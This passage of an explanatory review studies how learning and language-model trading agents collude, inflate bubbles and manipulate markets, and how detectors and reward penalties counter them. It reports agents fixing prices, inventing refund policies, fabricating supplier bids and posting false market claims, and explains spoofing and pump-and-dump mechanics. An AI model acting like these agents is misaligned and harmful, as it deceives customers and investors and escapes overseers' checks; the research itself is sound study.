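The delay was therefore no obstacle, but the method needed far more experience than the 10,500 steps on which Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent. The main search scored 32,000 candidate networks on three runs of 2,000 days each, or 192 million simulated trading days.

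## Several learning agents: collusion and coordinated bubbles

Zhou and colleagues' neural network faced 20,000 scripted investors whose habits never changed. If a second learning agent joins a market, each agent's environment changes whenever the other updates its policy, so the convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies. No general theorem predicts where such a group will settle, so researchers have to run the agents together and observe what happens, as Cartea and colleagues did with their two spoofing market makers. In larger experiments, some agents have held back from competing and others have inflated prices together.

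### Trading too little, or pushing the price too far

Suppose a contract is usually worth $100, but two speculators know that today it will pay $112. Every unit they buy raises the price by one cent. The table shows what each speculator earns from different orders.

| | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 each | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
| Cartel | 300 each | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
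| One speculator breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

The first row is competitive because neither speculator can gain by changing her order alone. A cartel, which maximises the members' joint profit, buys less and so pays a lower price. But each member could then earn $225 more by placing a larger order while the other keeps to the cartel's smaller one.

Tacit collusion means keeping profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. In this market, speculators collude by trading less than they would if they competed. The price stays too close to $100, so other investors learn less about the contract's true value. A manipulator would instead move the price away from that value, for example by pushing it to $118 and selling to trend followers. A regulator looking for unusual price movements could miss collusion because it makes prices move too little.

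The same market shows why learning is harder when both speculators learn at once. When the other speculator buys random amounts between 300 and 400 units, an order for 400 earns $1,800 on average. Once the other speculator has learned to buy 400 every time, the same order earns $1,600.

### A market with two learning speculators

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning agents in a repeated version of this market. In each period, a new asset trades once and then pays its value, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation close to 1. Two speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders place random orders. Information-insensitive investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the long-run average value and selling when it is above.

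A market maker sets the price to keep its own holding small and the price close to the value. This gives

p = [ξ²·v̄ + ξ·y + θ·E(v | y)] / (ξ² + θ)

Here v̄ is the average value, y is the total order from speculators and noise traders, and E(v | y) is the market maker's estimate of the value given y. ξ measures how strongly the information-insensitive investors respond to the price, and θ, fixed at 0.1, is the weight on accurate pricing. With ξ = 500, the price is almost exactly 1 + y/500. With ξ near zero, the price is close to the market maker's estimate.

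Each speculator observes the current value, the last value and the last price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. Its table has 46,500 entries. The learning rate is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.95, and exploration fades slowly enough that each speculator tries each order size at random about 1.3 million times, spread over the asset's 10 possible values. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when no agent's policy had changed for a million periods. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

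They measure collusion by

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the speculators' average profit, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit of a perfect cartel. A score of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. When noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. That is most of what collusion could add, since even a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than competitors do.

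The score is hard to interpret, however, because the designers limited the agents to 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one (290 to 410 units in the example). Two agents that picked from this list at random would score about 0.68, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence of learned collusion by itself. A control experiment by Dou and colleagues provides stronger evidence. When they removed the last price from what the agents observe, the score fell to zero. The list of orders therefore doesn't force the agents to collude, and their collusion at low noise depends on seeing the last price.

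Greater collusion among speculators makes prices less informative, reduces liquidity and leaves prices further from true values. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders, and liquidity by how little a random order adds to the market maker's position. In the example, a score of 0.75 corresponds to each speculator buying 350 units. The price reaches $107, which is $5 below the true value, compared with $4 under competition, and informativeness is 23% lower.

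The information-insensitive investors bear most of the cost when ξ = 500. At low noise, each speculator earns about 54 per period and these investors lose about 108. They would lose most of this to better-informed traders even without collusion. The model's formulas give a competitive profit of about 49 per speculator, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

### Punishment through the price

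In the example, a speculator who deviates from the cartel gains $225 today. If both speculators then compete for two periods, she earns $200 less in each than she would have in the cartel. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth $371 today, so deviating is unprofitable. In this arrangement, which economists call a price-trigger strategy, the speculators trade cautiously until the price moves suspiciously far, then compete for a while before returning to cautious trading.

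Q-learning agents have no model of their rivals, so they cannot arrive at this arrangement by reasoning about each other. Dou and colleagues explain how they might learn it. While both agents explore, large orders earn the most, because the other agent often places a small one. As exploration fades, both agents settle on large orders. The price then follows the asset's value closely, which lowers profits and, in turn, the Q-table entries for large orders.

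Eventually, small orders have the highest entries in states where the last price moved only moderately. When both agents place small orders, they earn another good profit and the price again moves moderately, which returns them to a similar state. Each repetition raises those entries. After a sharp price movement, large orders still have the highest entries, so both agents trade aggressively. This works as a punishment, although neither agent represents it as one. The explanation is heuristic, but it fits how trained agents behave.

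Dou and colleagues tested trained agents by adding an unexpected random order that moved the price against them. An order equal to 0.25% of an agent's average order had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both agents trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and less strongly in the period after that. The researchers also forced one agent to place a larger order once. That agent gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

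These responses closely match the theoretical price-trigger strategy, partly because the researchers set the theoretical punishment's length, trigger and probability to fit the simulations. The stronger evidence for this strategy is that the agents do not respond to a tiny shock, respond similarly to very different larger shocks, and do not collude when they cannot see the last price.

Noise prevents this kind of collusion by hiding who caused a price movement. In the example, a speculator does better by defecting if the price is so noisy that defecting raises the chance of a two-period punishment by less than about 61 percentage points. In the simulated market with ξ = 500, the most profitable defection from a cartel moves the price by about 0.12 when the value is a typical distance from its average. Random orders with a standard deviation of 0.1 move the price by only 0.0002, so the defection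 is obvious, but orders with a standard deviation of 100 move it by 0.2, which hides the defection.

Price triggers also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. Their orders become hard to distinguish from noise, even when there is little noise.

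### When bad luck removes a good trade

Agents in the noisy market still earned more than they would have under competition: when random orders had a standard deviation of 100, each speculator earned about 54, compared with 49 under competition and 55 in a perfect cartel. But when the researchers repeated their tests, neither a random shock nor a forced large order changed how the agents traded afterwards, so the threat of punishment could not have sustained these profits.

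Dou and colleagues attribute the profits to over-pruning, in which agents drop aggressive trades too readily after bad luck. In the earlier example, both speculators know that a contract will pay $112. One buys 300 units, and noise traders raise or lower the price by $6 with equal probability. The other compares only the immediate profits from ordering 400 units and 300 units.

| | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average |
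|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys 400 | −$400 | +$4,400 | $2,000 |
| Agent buys 300 | $0 | +$3,600 | $1,800 |

Suppose the agent's learning rate is 0.1 and its table has the correct entries for orders of 300 and 400 units, so it buys 400. If the noise traders sell, the entry for 400 rises from 2,000 to 2,240. The agent buys 400 again, and further experience brings the entry back towards 2,000. If the noise traders buy, the entry for 400 falls to 1,760, below the entry for 300. The agent then switches to buying 300 and no longer gets the experience that would correct the entry for 400.

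Bad luck can also push the agent away from the smaller order. Larger orders are more vulnerable because noise changes profit in proportion to the number of units traded. Suppose the estimate for the unused order has fallen to 1,000. The agent would abandon the large order if its estimate fell by more than 1,000, and the small order if its estimate fell by more than 800. But the large order's estimate varies by a third more, so it reaches 1,000 more easily. When noise is slight, neither estimate falls that far, and the agent keeps using the large order because its average profit is higher.

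Longer training doesn't fix the problem, because the learning rate stays at 0.01 and each entry therefore reflects mainly the last few hundred trials. The entry's standard error settles at about 7% of the random variation in a single trade's profit. With noise of 100, that is about 2 units of profit. An agent halfway between the cartel and competitive orders would gain only about 1.7 units by switching to the best order, so the error can easily hide the gain. With noise of 0.1, the error from this source is only about 0.002.

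Over-pruning is a credit-assignment error in which the update attributes a loss caused by noise traders to the size of the agent's order. The resulting smaller order isn't a rational response to what the other agent does. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, its profit rose and the other agent never retaliated, yet the first agent returned to its smaller order in the next period. The two forms of collusion also respond differently when the market changes.

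| Change | Price triggers, low noise | Over-pruning, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| More speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| Later rewards count for more | More collusion | Little effect |
| One agent trades more, once | Both trade aggressively next | No response |

The discount factor is especially useful for distinguishing collusion sustained by price triggers from collusion caused by a mistake about immediate profits. Future punishment can deter only an agent that gives weight to later rewards, so changing the discount factor should affect the first kind of collusion and make little difference to the second.

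The designers of a simulator could correct the error by subtracting the noise traders' effect from the reward, as in the counterfactual measures that Pignatelli and colleagues describe. In the example, buying 400 units would then earn $2,000 every time, and its entry would never fall below the smaller order's. But the speculators as a group profit from the error. In a draft from March 2025, Dou and colleagues let agents choose the parameter that controls how accurately they learn. The agents sometimes settled together on less accurate learning, although any one of them could have earned more by switching alone to a better algorithm.

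How much the agents collude at moderate noise is less clear. Goldstein describes collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle", whereas the 2025 paper reports it at every noise level, with the lowest scores in between. In both accounts, adding moderate noise makes these agents more competitive, and adding a lot reverses the effect.

### Market makers that stop exploring too early

A similar learning failure affects agents that quote prices. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied market makers in "Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets" (*The Review of Financial Studies*, 2026) and summarised their findings in HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026). Investors buy from whichever market maker offers the lowest price, so competition should drive prices down until the market makers earn no profit. In the simulations, prices fell at first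 and then stalled, sometimes at almost twice the competitive level.

The agents had trained on about a million simulated trades, and Colliard and colleagues estimate that they might need billions to learn to compete. They did learn to protect themselves by raising their prices when there was a greater risk of selling too cheaply to someone better informed. But the benefit of undercutting a rival was harder to detect, because a market maker that cuts its price may still lose money on that trade, and the agents stopped exploring before they had enough evidence.

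Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers do not condition their prices on the past. They therefore cannot punish a rival for an earlier price cut, and their high prices must have another cause. The speculators in the noisy market reached a similar result even though they could observe the last price.

Because the cause is poor learning, some standard remedies work badly. Regulators set the tick size, and a smaller tick makes it cheaper to undercut a rival. But halving the tick doubles the number of possible prices in the same range, so the agents try each price half as often. In the simulations, a smaller tick sometimes widened the spread. A rule meant to discourage spoofing by narrowing spreads could therefore widen them if learning agents set the quotes.

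Greater uncertainty about demand or the asset's value also weakened competition. The agents raised prices quickly when their profits came under pressure, but cut them slowly when conditions improved. With more market makers, the gain from undercutting became easier to detect, and prices gradually approached the competitive level.

### Doubts about training, and about the word "collusion"

Yang discusses Dou and colleagues' *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* in a set of slides with the same title, and asks whether firms really train trading agents for as long as the paper does. He also points out that market conditions change and that there may be too few observations to train an algorithm properly. Even at one trading period per second, the paper's shortest runs would take more than three years of US stock-market hours, and the longest about 8,500 years.

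Dou and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that firms train agents in simulated markets before using them, because training in real time is impractical. That addresses the training time, but the two speculators in the experiment also learned together from the beginning, whereas competing firms would train their agents separately. An agent that had learned to punish large price movements in one simulator might trade against a rival that had learned to respond to different movements, or to none.

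Over-pruning does not require such a match, because each agent makes its own mistake. It is therefore more likely than price-trigger punishment to persist when firms train their agents separately, provided their learning methods share a similar weakness. Dou and colleagues argue in their March 2025 draft that firms' systems often rely on similar underlying models. In their experiments, all speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this helps both forms of collusion but is not necessary.

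Yang also asks whether agents that behave as economic theory predicts have truly "learned" its principles. The evidence on price triggers supports only the narrower claim that the agents learned a response to past prices that would deter a rival from trading more. Nothing in their tables represents a rival or a punishment. Other traders face the same effect on prices whether or not the agents have learned the principles.

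A different objection is to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that it means a secret agreement, so researchers cannot find it in agents without agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Profits must exceed the competitive level, and each agent must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that some economists would not apply the word to over-pruning, because it involves no punishment.

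The dispute matters in practice because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, and these agents show neither. A ban on punishing rivals might cover the price-trigger agents, if an authority could test how they respond to unusual prices. It would not cover over-pruning, where the firm's agent simply trades less than would be profitable.

### Planning agents and coordinated bubbles

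The speculators discussed so far made prices move too little. Their asset expired after each period, so they could not buy it, inflate its price and sell it later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes experiments in a market where speculators can do this. The market includes positive-feedback traders and arbitrageurs, who trade against prices that have moved too far from the asset's value. The arbitrageurs face trading limits, so they cannot fully correct the price. A few informed speculators can trade ahead of both groups.

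In a simple example, speculators profit from creating a bubble if positive-feedback traders raise the price by more than arbitrageurs lower it. Suppose the speculators buy enough stock to raise its price from $100 to $110, paying $105 on average. Positive-feedback traders then buy, raising the price by $6, while arbitrageurs sell, lowering it by $2. The speculators then sell everything, lowering the price from $114 to $104 and receiving $109 on average. They gain $4 a share, the difference between the $6 and the $2.

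In this example, a bubble is profitable if the positive-feedback traders raise the price by more than the arbitrageurs lower it, and the difference covers trading fees. If the arbitrageurs had enough capital to remove the whole $6 by selling, the speculators would gain nothing. This agrees qualitatively with Dou's results, in which the speculators converged on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong. The same logic applies to a negative bubble, in which speculators push the price down, wait for others to sell, and buy back cheaply.

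This plan is harder for several speculators to carry out than for one. Once the bubble has formed, they face a problem that Dou calls time inconsistency. Suppose two speculators hold 100 shares each and the price has reached $120. If both wait one more period, feedback traders will lift it to $122. Selling 100 shares lowers the price by $5. If one speculator sells early, the rise ends and the price falls to $113 before the other can sell. The table shows what one speculator receives for her shares.

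| | Other waits | Other sells now |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | $11,700 | $11,050 |
| She sells now | $11,750 | $11,500 |

Before they start, both speculators prefer a plan in which both wait to sell, which would earn each $11,700. But at the top of the bubble, each does better by selling immediately, whatever the other does, so both sell early and receive $11,500. If they foresee this, they have less reason to help inflate the price.

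The other difficulty is that punishment is weak. In the earlier market, a speculator lost $200 in every period of renewed competition. In a bubble, the natural threat is to sell a large holding at once and bring the price down, but this hurts only someone who still owns overpriced stock. If a speculator refuses to join the early buying and no large bubble forms, the others have little to threaten her with.

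Dou reports that the agents overcame both difficulties with compounded price-trigger rules. In the example, one of the linked triggers could apply to selling. If the price falls before the agreed time to sell, both speculators treat the plan as broken and sell early in the next bubble too. Selling early now gains $50 but lowers the next bubble's reward from $11,700 to $11,500, a loss of $200. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as a speculator values a dollar from the next bubble at more than 25 cents today. Another trigger could make the speculators stop buying if the price rises too little, and stay out of the next few bubbles. A speculator who held back from buying would then lose profits from several later bubbles, even though no bubble had formed this time.

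These rules are only an illustration. Goldstein, who worked on both projects, says the agents' method resembles the price triggers in the collusion experiments but requires more to sustain it.

The agents also learn differently from those in the collusion experiments. Goldstein calls the earlier agents "reactive" because they respond only to outcomes they have experienced. The new agents use what he calls coupled Q-learning, which adds a planning module that predicts how an action now will change the states the agent faces later. Only the planning agents pushed the price past the asset's value together and then let it return.

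One reason may be that agents rarely find such a strategy by exploring. The agent that had to find the earlier three-step chain this way completed it eight times in a million sessions. If a bubble required two such agents, exploring independently, to complete the chain in the same session, they would succeed about once in 16 billion sessions. An agent that plans avoids much of this search, but it still has to learn how the other speculators respond.

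The designers supplied the planning module, the positive-feedback traders and the limits on arbitrage, all of which make bubbles easier to find or more profitable. The agents learned the timing and coordination themselves, without communicating. This result goes beyond what Zhou and colleagues showed, because their single network had no rival that could sell first.

It is harder to tell how much coordination adds. A planning agent trained alone in the same market might also create bubbles, since it would face neither of the two difficulties. Researchers could compare one speculator with two or more while keeping the total amount they can trade the same. If bubbles were as large with several speculators as with one, the triggers would be preserving almost all of a monopolist's ability to manipulate the price. If the bubbles were much smaller with several, competition would still be giving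 other traders some protection.

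## Trading and business agents that use language models

The speculators in Dou's experiments had to buy stock to start a bubble. An agent that can both trade and write can also raise a price by persuading people that the stock is worth more. In the classic version of this fraud, someone who owns a stock makes false or exaggerated claims about it, waits for others to buy, and then sells.

Posting a message costs almost nothing, whereas a benchmark manipulator has to overpay and a spoofer may have to buy the shares she pretended to want. But manipulation by posting depends on readers believing the message and trading on it, much as a pump-and-dump depends on trend followers.

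### A trading agent that posts on social media

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a reinforcement-learning trader to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and respond in ordinary language. The trader uses TD3, a refinement of the DDPG method that Tsaknaki and colleagues used. It observes its holding, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and picks a number between −1 and 1 that sets the tone of a social media post. Its reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

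The language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, writes the post. Byrd's program turns the second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and puts it in a prompt with the latest orders. The prompt has the model write as an opinionated stock analyst but doesn't mention the trader's holding or profit.

About once a minute, a scripted sentiment trader takes a random sample of the recent posts, and a second language model labels each one as positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The trader adds up the confidence scores for each label and trades in the direction of the highest total. Suppose it samples three negative posts with a confidence of 0.6 each and two positive posts with 0.7 each. The negative total is 1.8 and the positive total is 1.4, so it sells. One more positive post, with a confidence of 0.9, would raise the positive total to 2.3 and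 make it buy instead.

Only the trader learned from reward. Byrd did not tell it to manipulate anyone or explain what its two numbers did. He prompted Llama but did not train it, so it could not learn from profit to write more persuasive posts. Some of its posts were false anyway. One falsely reported that 10,000 shares had been sold within minutes and accused other traders of a pump-and-dump. The trader had chosen the tone of that post, but the false details came from Llama.

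The designer supplied much of the strategy. The second number could affect the trader's reward only by influencing the sentiment trader, much as the large order in Cartea and colleagues' experiments was useful only for tilting the order book. The reward was also mark-to-market, so the trader had to learn which tone suited its holding but did not have to learn to wait for a distant sale.

### What the posts earned

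Byrd tested the agents on recorded Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. For each security and day, the trader practised five times on one hour of trading, and Byrd then measured its profit on the same hour. The table gives the average profit across the nine securities, calculated from his result for each.

| | Learning trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone in the market | $518 | $11 |
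| Together, without the trader's posts | $533 | −$17 |
| Together, with the trader's posts | $803 | −$20 |

Posting raised the learning trader's average profit by $270, or about 50%, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to influence market prices through its posts.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each of the last two rows comes from 180 trials with widely varying profits. If we treat the trials as independent, the difference of $270 has a standard error of about $197, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing matching securities and days might give a more precise answer, but Byrd reports no significance test. Profits also changed substantially without any posts. When the sentiment trader joined the market, the learning trader's average profit fell by $400 on AMD shares and rose by $662 on Tesla shares.

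It is also unclear where the extra money came from. The sentiment trader lost only about $2 more per session when the learning trader posted, so nearly all of the $270 must have come from trading against the recorded orders. This is possible, since the sentiment trader's purchases can move the price and recorded orders cannot react. But the learning trader posted only about twice a minute, while Byrd's program generated other posts from 100 orders a minute. If the sentiment trader was equally likely to sample any post, at most about 2% of what it read came from the learning trader. A share that small would change its decision only when the other posts were almost evenly divided.

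Byrd reports profits, but not whether the trader posted optimistically when it held stock and pessimistically when it had sold short. A useful control would be to run the trained agent with the tone of each post chosen at random. If it still earned about $800, learned manipulation could not explain the increase. The posts also need testing on new data. Byrd tested them only on the hour the trader had practised on, and the trader's average profit when alone fell from $518 on that hour to $20 on a later half-hour.

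*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that a single unverified post can become a market-level signal if enough similar language-model traders read it, because they will all trade in the same direction. The paper's backtest leaves out the agents' own price impact, so it does not measure how far the price would move. Byrd's sentiment trader never learns to distrust the feed, so he suggests replacing it with a learning agent to find out how much manipulation would make readers start ignoring the posts.

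### A vending-machine business told to maximise profit

A language model can also make the business decisions itself. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested this with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models in business tasks. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they asked 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and maximise profit.

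Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. In some runs an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The researchers neither told the agents to behave unethically nor forbade them to.

Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Others agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. The researchers describe a "broad pattern" of misconduct, but the article doesn't report how often a typical model behaved this way.

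Part of the misconduct seems to have come from charging the agents for the text they processed. They paid this fee on top of $2 a day to operate, so careful reasoning cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most, often without review. The fee gave them a reason to neglect customers even when a refund would have been cheap.

Andon Labs later ran a similar test with newer models. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Customers can benefit when a cartel member breaks an agreement by cutting its prices. But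 Claude Opus 5 also fabricated bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), and that is deception regardless of its effect on prices.

### Why a prompt is different from a reward

Byrd's trader began with no useful strategy and learned one through rewards that changed its network. The vending agents' developers had finished training them before the simulated year began. Their prompt included the instruction "Maximise profit", but no reward updated the models when the business made money.

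The training data for these models almost certainly included descriptions of cartels, refund disputes and negotiating tricks. An agent could therefore propose a minimum price by email even if it had never profited from price-fixing. By contrast, the Q-learning speculators studied by Dou and colleagues could not communicate, and they took at least 20 million trading periods to settle on their strategies.

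The vending agents adapted during the year, changing how they handled refunds. A language model can do this without further training because the text it reads before each decision includes its earlier decisions and their results. The study is better evidence that a model may use what it already knows about misconduct when its instructions mention only profit. It is poor evidence that rewarding profit in a market teaches misconduct. Earlier training may also have rewarded similar behaviour in other tasks, and the vending experiment cannot separate the effects of that training from what the model had learned from text.

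Researchers could partly separate the effects of prior knowledge and learning by changing which actions are profitable. Suppose refusing a refund saved $2 but lost $10 in future sales. An agent trained by reward should learn to give refunds if it explores enough. A prompted agent might keep refusing them because it associates strict refund policies with profit, or always give them because it associates good service with profit.

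The exact wording of the instructions also matters for prompted agents. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far above it the prices rose. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models in a simulated auction used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Their only stated goal was to maximise cumulative profit, but the prompt also described each agent as a pure execution algorithm, which may have discouraged the models from considering anything else.

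Penalties can also affect language models differently from reinforcement-learning agents. In the spoofing model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, a large enough penalty always made honest trading optimal, because the agent subtracted it from its reward. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing agents subject to environmental rules. It found that specifying a penalty can turn a legal obligation into a cost-benefit calculation that favours breaking the rule. A model may therefore break a rule that it would have obeyed if the prompt had not mentioned a penalty.

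Explicit prohibitions seem to help. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. In that study people asked the models to cheat, whereas Soltes and Jung's agents chose misconduct without being asked.

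Prompted agents may also leave more evidence of purpose. Soltes says that the vending agents' reasoning logs can sometimes be read as something like *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law often requires. A Q-table contains nothing comparable. However, a language model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its decision. The company that trained the model might also be held legally responsible, even though it may know nothing about its customer's business.

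### Tests in financial markets

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, would be a natural place to test language models for manipulation. Existing experiments cover parts of the problem. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave ten language-model traders $10,000 each and told them to maximise their final wealth, but it tested the design of the contracts, not manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated manipulation, but its bettors followed formulas rather than being language models.

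*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for spoofing by language models in a simulated order book and found none. The experiment ran 1,680 sessions with two Anthropic models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every minute for twelve minutes, the model saw the order book, its open orders and its completed trades, and chose its next orders. Its task was either to buy 40 units cheaply or to act as a market maker while keeping its holding within 30 units. In some sessions, other traders' quotes followed the order-book imbalance, so a large misleading order could have moved the price.

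The main detection rule raised an alert only if an agent placed an order at least three times the usual quantity at the best price, cancelled it within three minutes with less than a tenth of it filled, and traded on the opposite side in the meantime. Other rules covered misleading orders that an agent had split up or spread over several prices.

None of these rules raised an alert. The only alerts were for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded with one of its own earlier orders. When no control blocked such orders, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions, and the reminder reduced its legitimate trading without detectably affecting its alerts. Deliberate self-trading is a form of manipulation, but these trades may have been mistakes by a model that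 kept quotes on both sides of the market.

The absence of spoofing is some evidence that the models don't spoof, but it is limited. In 1,080 of the sessions, controls rejected very large orders and orders at too many prices, which prevented much of the behavior the detector was designed to flag, so the evidence comes mainly from the other 600. Even if those sessions were independent, finding no cases would be compatible with spoofing in up to about 0.5% of sessions, and they were not fully independent because many shared the same market conditions. The models also had only about twelve decisions in which to discover that their orders moved the price, and Nandi and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

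The instructions also differed from those in the vending experiments. Nandi and colleagues gave the models ordinary trading tasks, not a general instruction to maximise profit. In a separate test, they described the simulator and the detection rules to Sonnet and asked it for an order schedule that would profit from the price response without raising an alert. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, saying the request was for spoofing designed to evade surveillance. The vending agents received no such request to recognise and refuse. A model that won't design a spoofing strategy on request might still spoof if its prompt asked only for profit, and these sessions did not test that.

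## Designing the reward so that manipulation does not pay

The language models in those tests were already trained, so the researchers could change only the models' instructions. A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning also chooses its reward. She can add a term that makes manipulation unprofitable, but she needs a program that can measure it.

### How directly a reward term sets behaviour

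The agents in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* trade cryptocurrencies on hourly data, and each holds nothing, half its limit or its full limit. Their shared basic reward is profit after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. The researchers made one agent a "manipulator" by giving it a bonus for every change in its holding and having it put little weight on later rewards. A "herd-follower" instead receives a bonus for holding more after the price has risen and less after it has fallen.

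Suppose trading costs 0.1% and recent volatility is 1%. Buying half its limit lowers the manipulator's reward by 0.5 × 0.1/1 = 0.05. If the bonus is 0.3 times the change in its holding, the same purchase adds 0.15. The agent gains 0.10 even if the price never moves, so it will keep buying and selling. The formula divides the trading cost, but not the bonus, by volatility, so each trade earns a larger net reward when volatility is high. This may be why short-term volatility was among the three inputs that most influenced the manipulator's choices.

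Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves a similar result for a herd-follower that considers only its next reward. If the bonus is large enough, the agent's best action is always to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, even when this loses money.

The October study can't show what such agents do to a market, because each agent trained separately on recorded prices, which even the manipulator's trades could not move. The researchers found that the manipulator's large losses were rarer than the other agents' but lasted longer. However, they base this on one training run per configuration and on visual inspection of charts, although the paper elsewhere mentions five runs.

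The study also suggests that penalties can deter an agent from holding an asset at all. The third type of agent, a "rational arbitrageur", was penalized for volatility and for frequent trading. With one of the two training methods, it learned to hold nothing in two of the three cryptocurrencies. The researchers attribute this to the strong volatility penalty.

### Training a recogniser

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd had no formula for identifying a manipulative sequence of ordinary actions, so he trained a neural network to score a trader's last 20 actions from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble spoofing.

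To produce examples, Byrd programmed a spoofer by hand. It bought stock at a price that looked fair, then placed spoof bids slightly below the best bid and kept moving them so that they stayed near the best price without trading. He ran the spoofer for 960 simulated days with various order sizes and distances from the best price, and a version that did not spoof for another 200. He then cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. About 85,000 of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer.

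Byrd kept a fifth of the sequences for testing. The recogniser he chose missed one of about 16,900 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms among about 505,000 others. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 0.998, and its recall (the share of spoofing sequences it caught) rounds to 1.000.

The test was easy in one respect, because the same hand-written program produced the spoofing sequences for both training and testing. The recogniser used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. Adding prices and quantities did not improve its accuracy in this market, but they might matter more on a real exchange, where honest market makers also place and cancel orders all day. Byrd's list of background traders includes no dedicated market maker, so the recogniser had little opportunity to learn to distinguish market making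 from spoofing.

### Using the score to guide the agent

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with learning agents. One received its ordinary profit-based reward and learned to spoof. For another, he multiplied the reward from each profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − score)

A sale that earned 100 and had a spoofing score of 0.9 added 10 to the agent's reward. Byrd applied this reduction only to profits. If he had also applied it to losses, a failed spoof would have lowered the reward less than an equal loss from legitimate trading.

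He also tried a method called action reranking, which leaves the reward unchanged but alters the agent's choices. Before each choice, the program calculates the score that would follow each possible action and multiplies that action's Q-value by 1 − score. Suppose the only options are placing a bid, with a Q-value of 3, and doing nothing, with a Q-value of 1. The agent would normally choose the bid 88% of the time. If the score would be 0.9 after the bid and 0 after doing nothing, the bid's Q-value falls to 0.3 and the agent chooses it 33% of the time. The formula works badly for negative Q-values, because multiplying −3 by 0.1 gives −0.3, which makes a suspicious action more likely.

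The table shows average results per simulated day. The last column gives the combined losses of the ten traders who predict prices from the order book.

| Agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | $13,000 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1,445,000 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |
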